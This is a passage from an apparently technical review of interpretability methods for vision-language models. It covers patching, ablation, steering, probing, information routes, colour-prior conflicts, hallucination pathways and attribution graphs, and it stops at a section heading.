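
### Ablation and steering

Ablation requires only one input. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, a value it may never have in normal use, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Both methods remove all the information the activation carries, which might include the question's language or the number of choices it offers. Patching from a closely matched input changes only what differs between the two inputs.

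In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) ablated attention heads in two vision-language models by replacing each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. They ranked the heads by how much this changed the probability of the correct answer. Removing the ten most helpful heads lowered the accuracy of one model, LLaVA, from 84.7 to 82.3 percent. Removing the ten most harmful heads raised it to 88.5 percent, while removing ten random heads left it at 84.6 percent.

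Wang and colleagues also tried steering, multiplying the outputs of helpful heads by up to 2 and reducing those of harmful heads, in some cases to zero. LLaVA's accuracy rose to 89.5 percent. They chose the heads using the same questions, so some of the gain may come from fitting those questions. On POPE, a separate benchmark of questions about whether an object is in a picture, the same changes raised accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points.

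Another form of steering adds a chosen direction d to the activations:

h′ = h + αd

where α sets the strength. In language models, researchers often add the direction only at the last token. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) adds it at every position, because visual information is spread over hundreds of image tokens, and tries strengths from 0 to 3. If a large α changes the answer, the direction can control the answer, but the model may never use the direction that way on ordinary inputs.

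Intervention experiments need a comparison with random changes of the same size. Liu and colleagues weakened components that they had linked to hallucinations, and the models named fewer absent objects. When they weakened the same number of random components in three of the models, hallucinations became more common, by 7.2 percentage points in one of them. The improvement therefore depended on which components they chose. The result also shows that weakening random components can change a model's answers in a consistent direction.

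### Estimating many patches at once

Patching the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B at every combination of its 34 layers and 256 image tokens would take 8,704 runs for one photograph. Liu and colleagues patched only whole attention and MLP stages, which still took 2 to 18 hours per model for 1,000 images on an H200, a high-end GPU.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted)ᵀ ∇M

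Here M is the output score, and ∇M is its gradient in the corrupted run, or how much the score would change for a very small change in each number of the activation. Multiplying ∇M by the activation's difference between the two runs estimates the patch's effect. One clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects for all components.

The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate between the corrupted value and the clean one. If the activation feeds a neuron that is inactive in the corrupted run, the gradient through that neuron is zero. The estimate is then zero too, although a real patch might activate the neuron and change the answer.

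Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared estimates with real patches in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The two methods agreed closely in GR00T N1.7, with a correlation of 0.946, but in π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. When the researchers reversed directions in the instructions, such as "left" and "right", the estimates for several layers of π0.5 were close to zero, although real patches had strong effects. To limit the number of real patches, researchers often run them only on the components with the largest estimates. This reveals which of those estimates are too high, but it misses components whose estimates are wrongly close to zero.

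### What counts as a corrupted image?

In text, an experimenter can swap "Eiffel Tower" for "Colosseum" and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. Pictures have no such replaceable units, because an animal, for example, covers many image tokens, and each token also carries information from the rest of the picture.

Early work avoided this problem by using noise. In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) built what they describe as the first causal tracing tool for a vision-language model, BLIP. BLIP has an image encoder, a question encoder that uses cross-attention to the image, and a decoder that produces the answer. The tool corrupts all 577 patch embeddings of the image before they reach the question encoder. The researchers call this adding noise, although their formula multiplies the embeddings by a random factor drawn from a normal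 distribution centred on 1. The tool then restores one clean state at a time, at each layer and token, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns.

They tested the tool on questions about colour, which BLIP answered correctly 80 percent of the time. They had to judge how much noise to add, because too little left almost nothing to restore and too much meant that restoring a single state had no effect. They tried levels from 0.1 to 30 and chose 5. On average over 200 examples, restoring a state had a clear effect only in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the decoder.

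This could mean that BLIP hardly uses the image until the end. Palit and colleagues also suggest that the last layers may override earlier ones that still have a weak effect. The experiment's design may also contribute, because the question encoder draws on the image repeatedly. A state restored in an early layer takes in corrupted image information again in later layers, which can't happen to a state restored in the last layer.

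Zhang and Nanda later found more reason to doubt results based on noise when they compared it with swapping words in language models. For factual questions, noise made the peak in the middle layers two to five times higher than swapping did. They also examined sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". On ordinary sentences, the attention heads that copy the name gave "Mary" an average weight of 0.58. After a name was swapped, the heads worked the same way with the roles of the names exchanged. After noise was added, they split their attention almost evenly between the names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the components that normally direct these heads repaired the answer after a swap, but only about halfway after noise.

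Noise had therefore both removed the information and disrupted the mechanism. Patching in such a run partly measures how well a component works on inputs unlike any in training. Zhang and Nanda present this evidence as tentative and do not claim that all noise results are wrong. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping words gave a sharper peak than adding noise.

Golovanevsky and colleagues applied the swapping approach to images. They used labelled datasets to pair photographs that differ in one property, such as the animal, the state of an object or the expression on a face. They compared these image pairs with noise on the same model, BLIP. With noise, only the last MLP layers had a noticeable effect, whereas with image pairs the middle layers did too. They consider the image-pair result more reliable because it resembles what they found by swapping words in the question and what earlier studies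 found in language models. This agreement is only indirect support, because nobody knows which layers really matter in BLIP.

Real photographs of a puppy and a goat may also differ in lighting, pose and background, which the labels don't record, and a patch carries all of these differences. Patching also misses components that respond to what the photographs share. Components that detect an animal, for example, behave the same in both runs, so patching them changes nothing, even if the model could not answer without them.

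*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) flips a photograph horizontally when the answer to a question about it is "left" or "right". This reverses the correct answer but preserves the objects, colours and lighting. The study keeps only pairs for which the model answers both versions correctly. The method works only for questions about horizontal position.

Wang and colleagues designed V-SEAM for a wider range of questions. It edits one object, attribute or relation in a photograph and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. For the question "Is the apple red?", the language model GPT-4o generates a replacement colour, such as green. A segmentation program, SAM, outlines the apple, and an image editor, PowerPaint, recolours the area inside the outline. The researchers checked the edits by eye and discarded about 10 percent, which had either failed or changed something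 else. Golovanevsky and colleagues had found that generated images sometimes contained similar errors, such as extra fingers.

V-SEAM then keeps only the cases in which the model answers the original question correctly and changes its answer after the edit, because a patch can only restore an answer that has changed. But this also removes every case in which the model kept answering "yes" to a green apple, perhaps because it relied on what apples usually look like. The results therefore may not apply when the model fails to respond to the visible evidence. Wang and colleagues also used mainly yes-or-no questions, so the results may not extend to counting or multi-step questions.

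Matched images have become common since 2023, but some studies still use noise. In 2026, Liu and colleagues added noise at three times the normal variation of the image tokens, which reduced all five models they tested to chance accuracy. Noise works with any picture and any architecture, so it is convenient for comparing models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* keeps the image fixed. It shows the model an oddly coloured object, such as a blue strawberry, and varies only whether the prompt asks for the colour in the picture or the object's usual colour.

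### Erasing or flipping what a probe finds

Patching needs a second input. Causal probing in the narrow sense needs only a trained probe. A researcher trains one for some property, such as whether a photograph contains a boat, then uses it to change that property in the activations and lets the model finish its computation. For a linear probe with direction w, scaled to length 1, the simplest versions are

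erase: h′ = h − (w·h) w

flip: h′ = h − 2(w·h) w

Erasing removes the component of h along w, so this probe can no longer detect a boat. Flipping reverses that component, so the probe classifies a photograph with a boat as one without. A nonlinear probe has no single direction to remove, so researchers adjust the activation in small steps until the probe's prediction changes.

Erasing a probe's direction can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't use the property the probe was trained to detect, because the probe may have learned something else along with it. Suppose a probe is trained to detect boats, and nearly all the boats in its training photographs are on water. In an invented activation with two numbers, the first represents boats and the second represents water. The probe learns the direction (0.8, 0.6), which mixes the two. A photograph of a boat on water has the activation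 (2, 2). Erasing the probe's direction changes both numbers, turning the activation into (−0.24, 0.32).

Suppose the model is asked whether the photograph shows the seaside, and its answer depends only on the water signal. An intervention meant to remove the boat signal also lowers the water signal from 2 to 0.32, which changes the answer. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model uses boats to recognize the seaside.

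Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, developed a way to measure this. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the property it targets, and selectivity is how well it preserves other properties. Both run from 0 to 1, and the overall reliability is their harmonic mean:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

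To measure them, the researchers trained separate validation probes on different data, in which the properties did not correlate. They tested six methods on the language model BERT with sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy". The target property was whether the subject is singular or plural. The property to preserve was the number of the noun just before the verb, here "keys". These are the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at its best setting:

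| Method | Operation | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear flip | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear flip | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear flip | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | nonlinear flip | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method did well on both measures in every layer. The nonlinear flips were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12. Stronger interventions were more complete but less selective, so increasing an intervention's strength until the output changes also increases the risk of affecting properties it wasn't meant to change.

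AlterRep, which flips a property, scored much higher than INLP, which erases it, although both use the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because a flipped activation corresponds to a possible sentence, with "boys" in place of "boy", while an erased one would need a noun that is neither singular nor plural, which English lacks. The validation probes were not trained on erased activations either, so the low scores for erasure may partly reflect a limit of the measurement. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a newer method, HDMI, with perfect completeness and higher reliability than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on most of its tests. Both studies used text-only models. Data in which the properties do not correlate may be harder to find for photographs, where objects and backgrounds often occur together.

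*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching a single direction, instead of the whole activation, can mislead researchers even without correlated properties. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) for a puppy and (−1, 0) for a goat. No later layer uses the first number, and the second, which could change the answer, is zero for both animals. If a researcher patches only the diagonal direction, halfway between the two axes, from the puppy run into the goat run, the goat's activation becomes (0, 1). The second number now changes the answer, although it had no effect in either original run. Patching the whole activation would give (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged, so comparing the two patches can expose the error.

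## How does information from an image reach the answer?

A vision-language model computes the first word of its answer from the vector at the last position of the prompt. Attention has to bring visual information to that position. The last position may attend to the image tokens directly, or it may attend to the words of the question after those words have taken in the visual information.

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results about which route models use. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* reports that Neo, Ong and colleagues (2025) found a direct route from the image to the answer for recognizing objects, while Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) found that the information always passed through the question's words. Both groups blocked attention between sets of tokens and measured how much worse the model did. Blocking a connection shows whether a model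 can manage without it, but not whether the model normally uses it.

### Two routes through the language model

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow* tests whether the last position gets visual information directly from the image tokens or through the question's words. For example, the model might be asked for the shape in two drawings that are identical except that one shows a star and the other a circle. During the run on the star, a program replaces the vectors at the question's words, in every layer, with those from the run on the circle. The image tokens then carry a star, while the words carry whatever they took in from the circle. If the model answers "star", the last position got the shape from the image tokens, and if it answers "circle", from the words.

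The main experiments tested Qwen3-VL-4B on three kinds of question: what an object is (recognition), where it is in the picture (localization), and where it is relative to another object (relations). Each kind used 400 simple drawings of coloured shapes, as well as photographs from existing datasets. The third column below gives the result of the competition on pairs where the model answered both versions correctly. The last two columns give the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, from a separate experiment that blocked attention.

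| Question | Pictures | Answers that followed the words | Last position cut off from image | Words cut off from image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | drawings | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | photographs | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relations | drawings | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relations | photographs | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Localization | drawings | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization | photographs | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

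Information for recognition therefore takes the direct route, while information about relations goes through the words. The recognition result for photographs rests on only 61 pairs, compared with 959 for relations and 1,770 for localization.

Patching one layer at a time shows at which layers the information moves. For relations, patching changes the answer at the image tokens in the early layers, at the question's words in the middle layers, and at the last position in the late layers. Once information about the relation has reached the question's words, changing the image tokens no longer affects the answer. For recognition, patching the question's words has no effect at any layer.

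For localization, information takes a different route in drawings than in photographs. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow* suggests this may be because the drawings contain a single shape on a white background, whereas a photograph usually contains other objects, so the model may first have to work out which one the question is about. The paper also suggests that, more generally, image tokens supply simple attributes and the model combines them at the word positions. The experiments are consistent with this idea but don't test it separately, because they patch whole groups of tokens and don't identify the attention heads and MLPs that combine the attributes.

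Listing the possible answers in the prompt can also change the route. When the prompt included a list such as "circle, square, star, triangle", patches on the text began to change the model's answers to recognition questions. Rephrasing the relations question made little difference, and at least 86 percent of answers followed the words across four wordings.

The pattern was similar in other models. InternVL3.5-4B used the same routes as Qwen3-VL-4B, though patches on its text positions had somewhat weaker effects. LLaVA-1.5-7B differed only in using the words for localization even in the drawings. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, each task used the same route as in the 4-billion version, although the 8-billion version followed the words on only 79.5 percent of the drawn relations.

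### What happens when a route is blocked

Setting the attention weights between two groups of tokens to zero in every layer blocks the route between them, and the remaining weights scale up so that they still add to one. As the table shows, cutting the last position off from the image tokens did not lower accuracy at all, so recognition does not depend on the direct route. Qwen3-VL-4B can evidently get the object's identity from the question's words when that route is blocked, even though it does not use them when both sources are available.

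A second experiment confirmed that the words contain this information. The researchers replaced the picture with random noise and patched in the word vectors from a run on the original picture. The model recognized every drawn shape and 81.9 percent of the photographed objects. With a plain black or white picture instead of noise, it recognized 91.7 percent of the photographed objects.

The same word vectors have no effect on recognition while a real picture is present, but are almost enough for it once the picture is gone. Backup heads in text-only models usually make up for only part of a loss, whereas this fallback makes up for nearly all of it. A researcher who used only noise or only blocking could mistake the fallback for the model's normal route.

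In the noise experiment, the result for localization in drawings also depends heavily on the measure. Patching the words restored only 8 percent of the lost probability of the correct answer, but accuracy was 100 percent because the correct answer always ranked highest among the four permitted ones (top, bottom, left and right). The model's top answer overall was "center" in 399 of 400 cases. Even with the original drawings, it was "center" in 184 cases, so the model's perfect score on this task depends on restricting the answers.

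Blocking attention had a very different effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B. When the words could not attend to the image, its recognition of drawn shapes fell from 100 to 24.5 percent, the same as its score without a picture. Yet in the patching experiments it appeared to use the direct route for recognition, like the other two models, so the direct route is apparently not enough by itself for this model.

The two results may be compatible, because patching between a star and a circle changes only what differs between the pictures, whereas blocking removes all the information the words receive from the image. In LLaVA, the words may have to receive information common to both pictures, such as the presence of a single object, before the last position can read the object's shape, though the experiments do not test this. Blocking may also put the words into a state that the later layers were not trained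 on.

Visual information may also reach the last position by other routes. Cutting the last position off from the question's words lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score by at most 2 points on any task, even relations, where patching had shown that the words carry the answer. The information could pass from the words to the special tokens that mark where an image or a speaker's turn begins and ends, and from there to the last position. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow* neither patched nor blocked these tokens.

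### Which image tokens matter?

The experiments so far treat all the image tokens as one group. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) tested whether the tokens that cover an object matter most for a question about it. They looked inside vision encoders, starting with CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text. They restored one token at one layer in a run on a noisy picture, then compared the share of the score that returned with how much the token's patch overlapped a box drawn around the object in the text.

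Across 100 samples from CLIP, the correlation between a token's effect and its overlap with the box was only 0.062. It rose slightly in the later layers but stayed weak. For the description "the lady with the blue shirt", some of the most influential tokens lay outside the box.

The researchers repeated the test on larger models, including DeepSeek-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL, using two other ways of corrupting the image. The average correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.09. Kumar S and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and they had only one run for one model, SmolVLM.

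The measure of overlap makes these figures hard to interpret. It divides the area that the patch and the box share by the area they cover together. A patch entirely inside a large box gets a low overlap because it fills only a small part of the box. Kumar S and colleagues give the example of a token that restored 71.8 percent of the score with an overlap of 0.049, but a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size would have an overlap of 0.05. The influential tokens with no overlap are stronger evidence.

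The model may still be using the object when such tokens affect its answer, because every layer of the encoder mixes information between patches. A token that started as a piece of sky may carry information about the lady's shirt by the time the researchers restore it. The correlation would also be low if a few tokens on the object mattered a great deal and the rest hardly at all. The experiment shows that the position of an influential token is a poor guide to the information it carries.

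### When a picture contradicts the usual answer

A model shown a blue banana and asked its colour may answer "yellow". As with the six-fingered hand, the language model may never have received the visual information, or its prior may have outweighed it. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* examines this in ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 493 pictures of recoloured objects. The models mostly scored the pictured colour higher than the object's normal colour, from 58 percent of the time in InternVL2 to 96 percent in LLaVA-OneVision and the largest Qwen2-VL.

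The study follows the competition through the layers with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the vector at an earlier layer. This gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. On average, "blue" took a lasting lead over "yellow" 36 percent of the way through DeepSeek-Janus and 71 percent of the way through Qwen2-VL. Models that reached this point earlier were not reliably more accurate. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2 both reached it about two thirds of the way through, yet they had the highest and lowest accuracy among the seven smaller models.

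The study then compares the examples each model got right with those it got wrong. If information about the blue had failed to reach the language model, the vectors for blue and yellow bananas should be more alike in the failures. In most models, they were about equally far apart in both groups. The ratio of the distance in the successes to the distance in the failures ranged from 0.81 to 1.20. Linear probes could also decode the pictured colour a tenth of the way through the network, and their confidence was about the same in both groups.

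This is good evidence against the simplest version of the perceptual explanation, in which the colour is missing altogether. LLaVA-v1.5 is the one exception among the smaller models. Its blue and yellow vectors were 20 percent further apart in the successes than in the failures, a significant difference but one based on only 33 failures. The distance also reflects every difference between the two pictures, including any traces of the editing, so a large distance does not show that the colour itself is clear.

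The study also reports that, across seven models, the gap between the two final scores predicts a model's success rate much better than the distance between the vectors (a correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.20). But the study counts a success whenever "blue" has the higher final score, so a strong correlation between the average gap and the success rate is almost guaranteed and does little to explain why the wrong colour scores higher.

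To test causation, the researchers patched nine of the models on 100 pictures each. They ran the model on the blue banana and inserted vectors from a run on an ordinary yellow one at a single layer, shortly before or around the crossover. The table shows how many answers changed from the pictured colour to the usual one.

| Model | All positions | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
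| DeepSeek-Janus | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 (7B) | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 68 | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2 (8B) | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 (13B) | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| InternVL2 (26B) | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 84 | 84 | 0 |

*Arbitration Failure* takes the first column as proof that the chosen layers cause the decision. However, replacing the vectors at every position gives all later layers exactly the input they had in the yellow-banana run, so they should produce the yellow-banana answer whichever layer the researchers choose. No answer changed from "yellow" to "blue" in 900 runs, which is equally unsurprising because the inserted vectors come from a picture of a yellow banana.

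The other two columns show that at these layers the colour is still in the image tokens. Patching only the last position, the standard method in text-only models, changed at most 1 percent of answers from the pictured colour to the usual one and left 90 to 98 percent unchanged. These results don't show how the usual colour sometimes overrides the pictured one, because a yellow banana gives the model both visual evidence and a prior for "yellow".

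The researchers also tried to correct the errors by steering with the average difference between runs on recoloured and ordinary pictures. A second version used an SAE to strengthen features linked to the pictured colour and weaken those linked to the usual one. On 293 pictures not used to find the directions, the best settings raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points in three models.

Steering worked best early in the network. In InternVL2, it added up to 3.8 points at layer 3 but at most 0.3 around the crossover, the layer where the logit lens shows one colour overtaking the other. The crossover may therefore be too late to change the outcome. The numbers are small, though, and the largest gain came from 14 corrected answers and 3 new errors at the best of five layers.

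### Asking for the usual colour

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* studies the opposite mistake. It shows a model a picture of a blue strawberry, for example, and asks what colour a strawberry usually is. With normally coloured pictures, five models from the Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma families answered 92 to 96 percent of such questions correctly. With recoloured pictures, accuracy fell to between 18 and 56 percent, because the models often gave the colour in the picture.

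The title is compatible with the findings on blue bananas because the two studies examine different errors. In both, models tend to follow the picture. *Arbitration Failure* examines the minority of cases where models should follow the picture but do not, and *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* examines cases where they should not follow it.

The patching experiments copy an activation at the last position between two runs on the same pictured object, one asking for its colour "here" and the other for its usual colour. They include only examples where the model answered both questions correctly, which leaves between 73 and 212 of 467, depending on the model. The results for the smallest Qwen model therefore describe only the 16 percent of examples where it could ignore the pictured colour when asked for the usual one.

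Copying the residual stream from the "here" run makes the model report the pictured colour from a fairly early layer onward. Copying it from the "usually" run has the opposite effect, but starting 3 layers later in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 19 layers later in LLaVA-NeXT. The researchers then measured how far copying each attention head's output moved the answer, and selected the 8 to 24 heads per model that moved it most strongly toward the answer from the run they were copied from. Most of these heads are in the second half of the network.

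Setting all the selected heads to zero at the last position changed 68 to 96 percent of the answers that gave an object's usual colour, but at most 7.5 percent of those that gave the colour in the picture. The study concludes that models report what is in the picture by default, and that a small group of heads has to override this to produce a remembered answer.

Some late heads output the answer itself. The logit lens, applied to the difference in these heads' outputs between the two runs, ranks the pictured colour among the top 20 words in over 80 percent of examples. Most of the other heads have no direct effect on the answer's score. In Qwen and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads attend less to the image when the question asks for the usual colour. In PaliGemma, their attention barely changes, so the difference must lie in what they read from the positions they attend to.

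The effect can also be concentrated in one head or spread across many. In PaliGemma 3B, removing one head changed 58.7 percent of the usual-colour answers. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, removing any single head changed no more than 9.4 percent, but removing all 21 together changed 68.4 percent. Testing heads one by one would have missed most of the mechanism in that model.

The main difficulty is that heads chosen by changing the question may respond to the instruction. If a model needs certain heads to register the word "usually", removing them would make it answer as if the question were about the picture. To check this, the researchers repeated the selection, keeping the question fixed and switching the picture between its ordinary and recoloured versions. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed after they removed each set of heads.

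| Model | Heads found by changing the question: usual / pictured | Heads found by changing the picture: usual / pictured |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 84.9 / 1.4 | 1.4 / 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.4 / 2.4 | 0.5 / 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0 / 7.5 | 3.8 / 32.1 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9 / 0.8 | 35.7 / 17.4 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7 / 1.7 | 25.7 / 1.8 |

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* reports that pictured-colour answers change at most 40.6 percent of the time, compared with 68 to 96 percent for usual-colour answers, so pictured-colour answers still look more robust. But in the Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT, removing heads found by changing the picture has the opposite effect. It damages pictured-colour answers and leaves usual-colour answers almost intact. The method used to find the heads therefore partly determines which kind of answer seems to depend on a few of them.

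A test on other conflicts, such as a snowplow clearing sand, found most of the same heads. Removing the heads found in this test changed 38 to 59 percent of the usual answers and 4 to 14 percent of the pictured ones, though there were only 17 to 33 examples per model. This shows that the heads are not specific to colour, but it doesn't establish what they do, because the test again compares two questions about one picture. The researchers propose asking both questions about both kinds of picture, which could separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the conflict.

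### Objects that are not in the picture

A model can also answer wrongly when nothing in the picture directly contradicts its learned associations. Asked whether there is a fork beside a plate, it may answer "yes" even when there is none, because the two often appear together. Liu and colleagues tested five models with 1,000 yes-or-no questions about objects that often occur with those in the picture. The models wrongly reported an absent object 13 to 16 percent of the time.

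Researchers compared how much restoring each attention or MLP stage affected correct and incorrect answers. In each model, the two effects differed clearly at between 26 and 48 stages. Stages that affected correct answers more, which they call the grounding pathway, were mostly in the middle and later layers. Stages that affected incorrect answers more, the hallucination pathway, were mostly in early layers and at the two ends of the network. Otherwise, the layer-by-layer patterns had little in common across models, even between two sizes of InternVL3.

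Weakening the hallucination pathway reduced false reports of absent objects by 40 to 76 percent on 400 separate questions, while accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. The smallest reduction was from 5 to 3 percent in LLaVA-v1.6, or about four fewer errors among the roughly 200 questions about absent objects. Switching off the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to about 50 percent, which is chance for these questions. In four models, it also reduced false reports to zero, because those models answered "no" to every question. A drop in hallucinations is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy figure.

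The same changes also reduced errors about relations between objects by 36 to 47 percent in three models. They had less effect on errors about attributes such as colour, which clearly improved in only two models. Errors about which objects are present may therefore share more of their mechanism with relation errors than with attribute errors.

Liu and colleagues also found that restoring parts of the grounding pathway usually moved the model toward the correct answer on questions it had originally got right, and away from it on questions it had got wrong. They conclude that these parts have come to represent the model's false expectation. A simpler explanation is that patching restores whatever the original run contained. If the model wrongly answered "yes" with the intact image, restoring activations from that run should bring back the wrong "yes", whether or not those parts caused the error.

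### Why do the studies disagree about text positions?

Patching text positions changed almost no answers in *Arbitration Failure*, determined most answers about relations in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow*, and recovered almost every answer when the image was noise. Several differences between the experiments could explain why the results vary.

The most likely explanation for the two studies' different results is that they tested different tasks. Naming the colour of a banana is similar to naming a shape, which Qwen3-VL-4B also does without passing the information through the question's words. The studies conflict only if the result for colours is treated as a general rule. The evidence for this explanation is fairly strong because the same method finds different routes for different tasks within one model.

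The effect of patching text positions also depends on the type of corruption. When a real picture is in place, the image tokens outweigh a conflicting signal in the text, so patching the text appears to do nothing. Noise provides no such competing signal. A result of zero for text positions therefore means that the model does not rely on them under those conditions, not that they contain no visual information. Liu and colleagues used noise throughout, so some of the stages they identified may matter mainly when the picture is missing.

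The number of layers patched seems less important. For recognition, patching the text at every layer had no effect, just as patching it at a single layer had none in *Arbitration Failure*. The single-layer result is therefore probably not due to the image tokens refreshing the text afterwards. For relations, patching a single middle layer was enough. Patching three neighbouring layers at once gave the same pattern as patching one.

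The depth of the patch may explain some of the differences between models. Patching the image tokens alone kept nearly all of the effect in LLaVA-v1.5, which was patched at layer 12 of 32, but only 70 percent in Qwen2-VL, which was patched at layer 18 of 28. By that depth, some of the colour information may already have been copied into the text tokens, so that replacing either copy alone often fails. This would explain why patching the text alone changed no answers in Qwen2-VL, although patching everything changed 25 more answers than patching the image tokens alone. But depth cannot explain every difference, because the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL kept the full effect even though its crossover came more than halfway through the network.

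The last position raises a similar puzzle. Patches there rarely changed the answer in *Arbitration Failure* but are the basis of *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. Both studies tested LLaVA-NeXT. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, copying the last position from the "here" run changes half the answers by layer 12. In *Arbitration Failure*, the researchers patched near the crossover, which on average falls between layers 12 and 13. Patching depth therefore can't easily explain the difference in this model.

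The effect of patching the last position probably depends on what the two runs have in common. In *Arbitration Failure*, the runs differ only in the picture, so the patch has an effect only if information about the colour has already reached that position. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, they differ only in the question, so the patch can carry the instruction to report the picture while later layers still retrieve the colour from the image tokens. An early effect at the last position would then show where the model represents the instruction, before it has retrieved the colour.

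Patching the same models on a question that requires a comparison would test the explanation by task. *Arbitration Failure* has 727 pictures for such a question, in which the usual sizes of two objects are reversed, but it patches only the colour examples. If comparisons go through the words, text patches should change many of the size answers. But the size questions would need improvement first. When the researchers asked which object was smaller instead of bigger, the models' answers were consistent with their earlier ones only about half the time, which suggests that they were responding to keywords instead of comparing the objects.

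## What have attribution graphs of a vision-language model shown?

Patching can locate a banana's colour in the image tokens, but it does not identify the features that turn the colour into a word. Two research groups have used attribution graphs to look for such features in the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B. Yang and colleagues presented their graphs in February 2026 and worked through a handful of pictures in detail. In May, *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether transcoders pick out the parts of a picture that matter, and whether hallucinated answers have unusual graphs.

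### Adapting the method to pictures

Yang and colleagues gave each of their 34 transcoders 163,840 features, of which 48 can be active at any position. The training data was 144,000 passages of text, 144,000 captioned photographs from ImageNet, and 72,000 pictures with questions and answers from a collection called the Cauldron. If every passage had its full length of 2,048 tokens, the data contained about 295 million text tokens and 55 million image tokens. The transcoders therefore learned mostly from text, even though most examples had a picture.

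Yang and colleagues measured each transcoder's error as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect transcoder and 1 for one that always predicts the average output. Transcoders trained on text and images had lower errors in every layer than those trained on text alone, with the largest gap in the middle layers. However, each transcoder was tested on the same kind of data it was trained on, so the two sets of errors come from different tests. The researchers suggest that images make the model's representations easier to explain, but activity at image tokens may just be easier to predict, for example because neighbouring patches of sky look alike.

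Yang and colleagues also extended the *circuit-tracer* program to handle Gemma's two-way attention among image tokens. In a text-only model, an arrow can run only from a token to itself or to a later token, but in these graphs it can also run from any image token to any other. For example, a feature at the top left of a photograph can receive a contribution from the bottom right. The graph still has no loops, because every arrow runs from an earlier layer to a later one.

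Each graph started with up to 7,500 features. Yang and colleagues pruned the graphs by influence at the usual thresholds, which in most cases left fewer than 2,000 features to interpret by hand. Their description of the method, however, mentions only a fixed cut-off for weak arrows.

The first few layers were the hardest to interpret, so the start of a path from the picture is less certain than its end. Many features in these layers were "dead", or almost never active during training. In the main text, Yang and colleagues describe early features as fine-grained patterns such as digits and textures, but in the supplement they write that they lack a mature method for extracting patterns and colours from these layers.

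### Mars and the space shuttle

Given a photograph of Mars and the words "This is the planet", the model continues with "Mars". In the graph, the image tokens activate features for planets in general, which feed into more specific ones. The last feature on the path represents both the appearance of Mars and the word, and it contributes most to the logit for "Mars".

The graph also showed that, in the middle and lower layers, the planet features activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contained neither. Few people would have thought to probe for this link. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model has learned visual associations that do not depend on text.

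The order of the prompt supports part of this conclusion. If the shuttle features were active at image tokens, the word "planet" cannot have activated them, because it comes after the picture. But language may have shaped the association during training, since the texts about Mars that SigLIP learned from may well have mentioned spacecraft. Or the supposed shuttle features may respond to something that many pictures of planets and shuttles share, such as a black background.

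Yang and colleagues do not report removing the shuttle features, so it is unclear whether the association helps the model answer "Mars".

The researchers infer from their graphs as a whole that features combining a visual concept with its verbal meaning first appear around layer 20, and that earlier layers mostly represent the two separately. They don't report how many such features each layer has, and their addition graph appears to contain an exception.

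### Swapping Mars for Earth

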